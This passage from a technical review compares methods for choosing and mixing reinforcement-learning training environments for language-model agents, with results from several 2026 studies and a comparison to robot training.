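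Zhu and colleagues then chose environments one at a time. Their method favours an environment that requires new abilities and penalises one that resembles or conflicts with those already chosen. They measure conflict from the gradient g, the direction in which training on an environment would change the network:

conflict(e, e′) = max(0, −cos(g_e, g_e′))

A positive value means a step that helps in one environment tends to hurt in the other. The table gives held-out results for Qwen3-VL-4B, where each run used the same total number of training samples.

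| Training environments | Single-step success | Multi-step score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 9.5 |
| All 170 available | 17.6% | 8.3 |
| 30 sampled across categories | 17.9% | 7.1 |
| 34 chosen without the conflict penalty | 18.5% | 6.8 |
| 30 chosen with the full method | 21.0% | 12.2 |
| The same 30, with help withdrawn gradually | 22.1% | 16.8 |

In the last row, the model began with written descriptions, hints and rules, which were removed as it improved. The selection was partly informed by the test environments, because the list of required abilities came from attempts in all 200 environments, including the 30 held out.

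Training on larger collections of text-based games can still transfer well. In *GlyphBench* (September 2026), Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn with text symbols. The trained model solved 63.48% of problems in Reasoning Gym, a separate set of reasoning tasks, and did better than the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. This is evidence that skills from games help with reasoning problems, though not that they help an agent act in an unfamiliar environment.

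The structure of the tasks may matter more than their number. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in six negotiation and scheduling environments. Training on one game improved performance on others with similar structures, and training on one broad game with several issues to negotiate helped in nearly all the others. Training on games with an unusual structure did not help in the other games.

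### Where the comparison with robots fails

Robot training also benefits from variety and suffers when the range is too wide, but the harm often has a different cause. A robot that can't observe friction has to compromise by pushing with the same force on every floor. A language-model agent can usually identify from the first observation whether it is in a shop or a kitchen, so one policy could in principle do well in both. If mixed training makes the agent perform worse, the likely cause is interference within the network, not missing information.

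*Dyad* (September 2026) gives a language model a separate component for choosing actions. Across three model sizes, it beat the original models in 47 of 48 evaluations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes reduced the models' general knowledge or coding ability. The closest robot example is the tasks with reversed controls, where a network that adapted its weights to the context did better than one that only received the context as input.

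Language models also start training with many skills, whereas most robot policies in the earlier experiments began as untrained networks and had none to lose. Researchers therefore need a language model's score from before training to recognise a loss, because the generalisation gap can't show one. After ALFWorld training, the second Llama model scored 52 points lower in WebShop than in ALFWorld, but its WebShop score had fallen by only 7.8 points. The rest of the gap reflects its gain in ALFWorld and the different difficulty of the two environments.

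Learning to predict the next state worked best for the robot arm that pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass, and it may also help language-model agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. The model's scores rose from 20.2 to 32.0 for predicting search results and from 52.0 to 63.5 for predicting responses in software engineering tasks, though it wasn't trained on either at that stage. The model only predicts responses, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would choose better actions.

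The format of observations can greatly affect a language model's performance even when the game is unchanged. In September 2026, Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, without extra training, in the survival game Craftax. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the map shown as a grid of symbols, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions, each averaged over five episodes. An agent may therefore fail in a new environment because it cannot interpret its observations, and testing it in the same environment with a familiar format would help distinguish this from a failure to plan.
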